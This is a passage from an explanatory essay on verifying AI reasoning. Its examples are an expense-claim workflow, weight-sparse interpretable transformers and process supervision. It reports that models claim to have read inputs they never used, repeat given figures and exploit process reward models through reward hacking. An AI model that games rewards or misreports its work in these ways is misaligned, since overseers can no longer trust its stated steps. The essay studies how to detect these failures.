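| Infers from the taxi company's contract that the receipt must match | Disappears, because the model never gets the contract |
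| Gives a total without properly reading the receipt | Remains |
| Accepts a receipt that an employee has altered | Remains |
| Compares €190 with a limit of $200 | Remains until the firm adds a step for currencies |

The log shows that the model received the receipt and returned a number, but not that the number came from the receipt. The taxi company's name is printed on the receipt, so the model could recognise the company and return a typical fare without reading the total. Asadi and colleagues found that models often described medical images they had never received. The firm could test for this by occasionally sending a blank image, or a familiar company's receipt with an unusual total.

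The check also depends on what the software sends to the model. Suppose the model misreads 20 of every 1,000 receipts. If it isn't sent the amount claimed, a wrong total will seldom happen to match, so nearly all 20 claims will go to a manager. If it is sent the amount, it can repeat that figure instead of reading the receipt, and inflated claims will pass.

Smaller steps are also easier to test. The firm can use a few hundred labelled receipts to measure how well the model reads totals, without testing every expense rule at the same time. But some steps require more than reading a document. If the rules require a dinner to have a business purpose, the workflow can ensure that a model receives the guest list and can record its answer, but it can't ensure that the model judged the list sensibly.

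A workflow also includes only the steps that somebody anticipated. If it doesn't cover a case, such as two employees sharing a taxi or a hotel refunding part of a bill, the firm has to write a new branch, pass the claim to a manager or let a model decide what to do next. The last option saves the most work but gives the model back some of the freedom that caused the original problem.

### Networks with most connections removed

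The designs above leave the model itself opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make a model's internal calculations readable by training networks in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight has the same effect as no connection between two parts of the network. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was not zero.

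The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part of the network was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

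One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections, and worked in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two signals at the opening mark. One is active for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention operation uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the point where the text ends.

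This is a complete account of how the model does the task, which attribution graphs of larger models don't provide.

Another circuit relies on a shortcut. Closing a list inside another list correctly depends on how many brackets are open. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text instead of counting the brackets. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would therefore cause errors, and they did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers had found the failure by reading the model's steps before they tested for it, which is the benefit that checking steps is supposed to provide.

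Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers had not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models to match the best systems. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of work on each. Even the bracket circuit had about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network when they counted the parts left out of their description.

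A readable circuit also explains the model's behavior only on the task for which researchers found it. Some nodes in the quotation circuit had other functions on other code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses this problem by trying to explain single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary networks.

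A sparse model that could read the expense firm's contracts and receipts is still a long way off. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and translating between their activations. In two early experiments, changing a signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the ordinary model altered the ordinary model's output as expected, though the effect was weaker in one of them. However, like a replacement model, the sparse model might use a different method to reach the same activations.

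### Rewarding each written step

Developers can also try to improve a model's steps by training it on them. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores each written step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a typical scheme that labels a step +1 if correct, 0 if neutral and −1 if wrong. A second model, called a process reward model, learns to predict these labels so that it can score new reasoning.

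In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared scoring a model's written steps with scoring only its final answers on school mathematics. Scoring the answers was enough to get correct answers and required less labelling. Scoring the steps, or approximating those scores, helped to get correct steps as well.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 500 solutions to each mathematics problem. Their paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reports that the model trained on step labels chose significantly better than those trained on outcomes, however much training data they used. This shows that step labels help to find correct solutions, but not that the written steps produced the answers, because the reward model's only input is text.

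Process supervision rewards a model for the steps it writes. A correct step such as "the receipt matches" earns +1 whether the expense assistant read the receipt or only recognised the vendor. Process supervision therefore affects the model's computation only where the model needs a different computation to write correct steps.

Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid the expense of labelling steps by hand, and some of their methods make this problem worse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a given step many times:

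score of a step = continuations that reach the correct answer / all continuations

If 6 of 8 continuations are correct, the step scores 0.75. In the firm's old records, managers approved every claim from a familiar vendor. A step such as "we always pay this taxi company" would therefore lead to the recorded decision almost every time and score close to 1, so the method would reward an openly stated shortcut.

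*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge that labels every step but is rewarded only for predicting whether the final answer is correct. According to the paper, the judge will learn to check the steps when it can't predict the outcome without checking them. On the old expense claims, the judge could predict the outcome from the vendor's name alone, so it would not need to check the steps.

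Models can also learn to exploit a process reward model's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training directly on the reward model's scores can raise them without improving the reasoning. The same kind of reward hacking made Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning misleading.

The firm could make step rewards more effective by changing the claims used in training. If familiar vendors sometimes overcharge and sometimes omit receipts, the vendor's name no longer predicts which sentences are true, so the assistant can earn more reward by checking the amounts and receipts. Software could label the sentences by comparing them with the actual amounts and receipts. After training, the firm would still have to change a receipt and see whether the assistant's sentence and decision change too.
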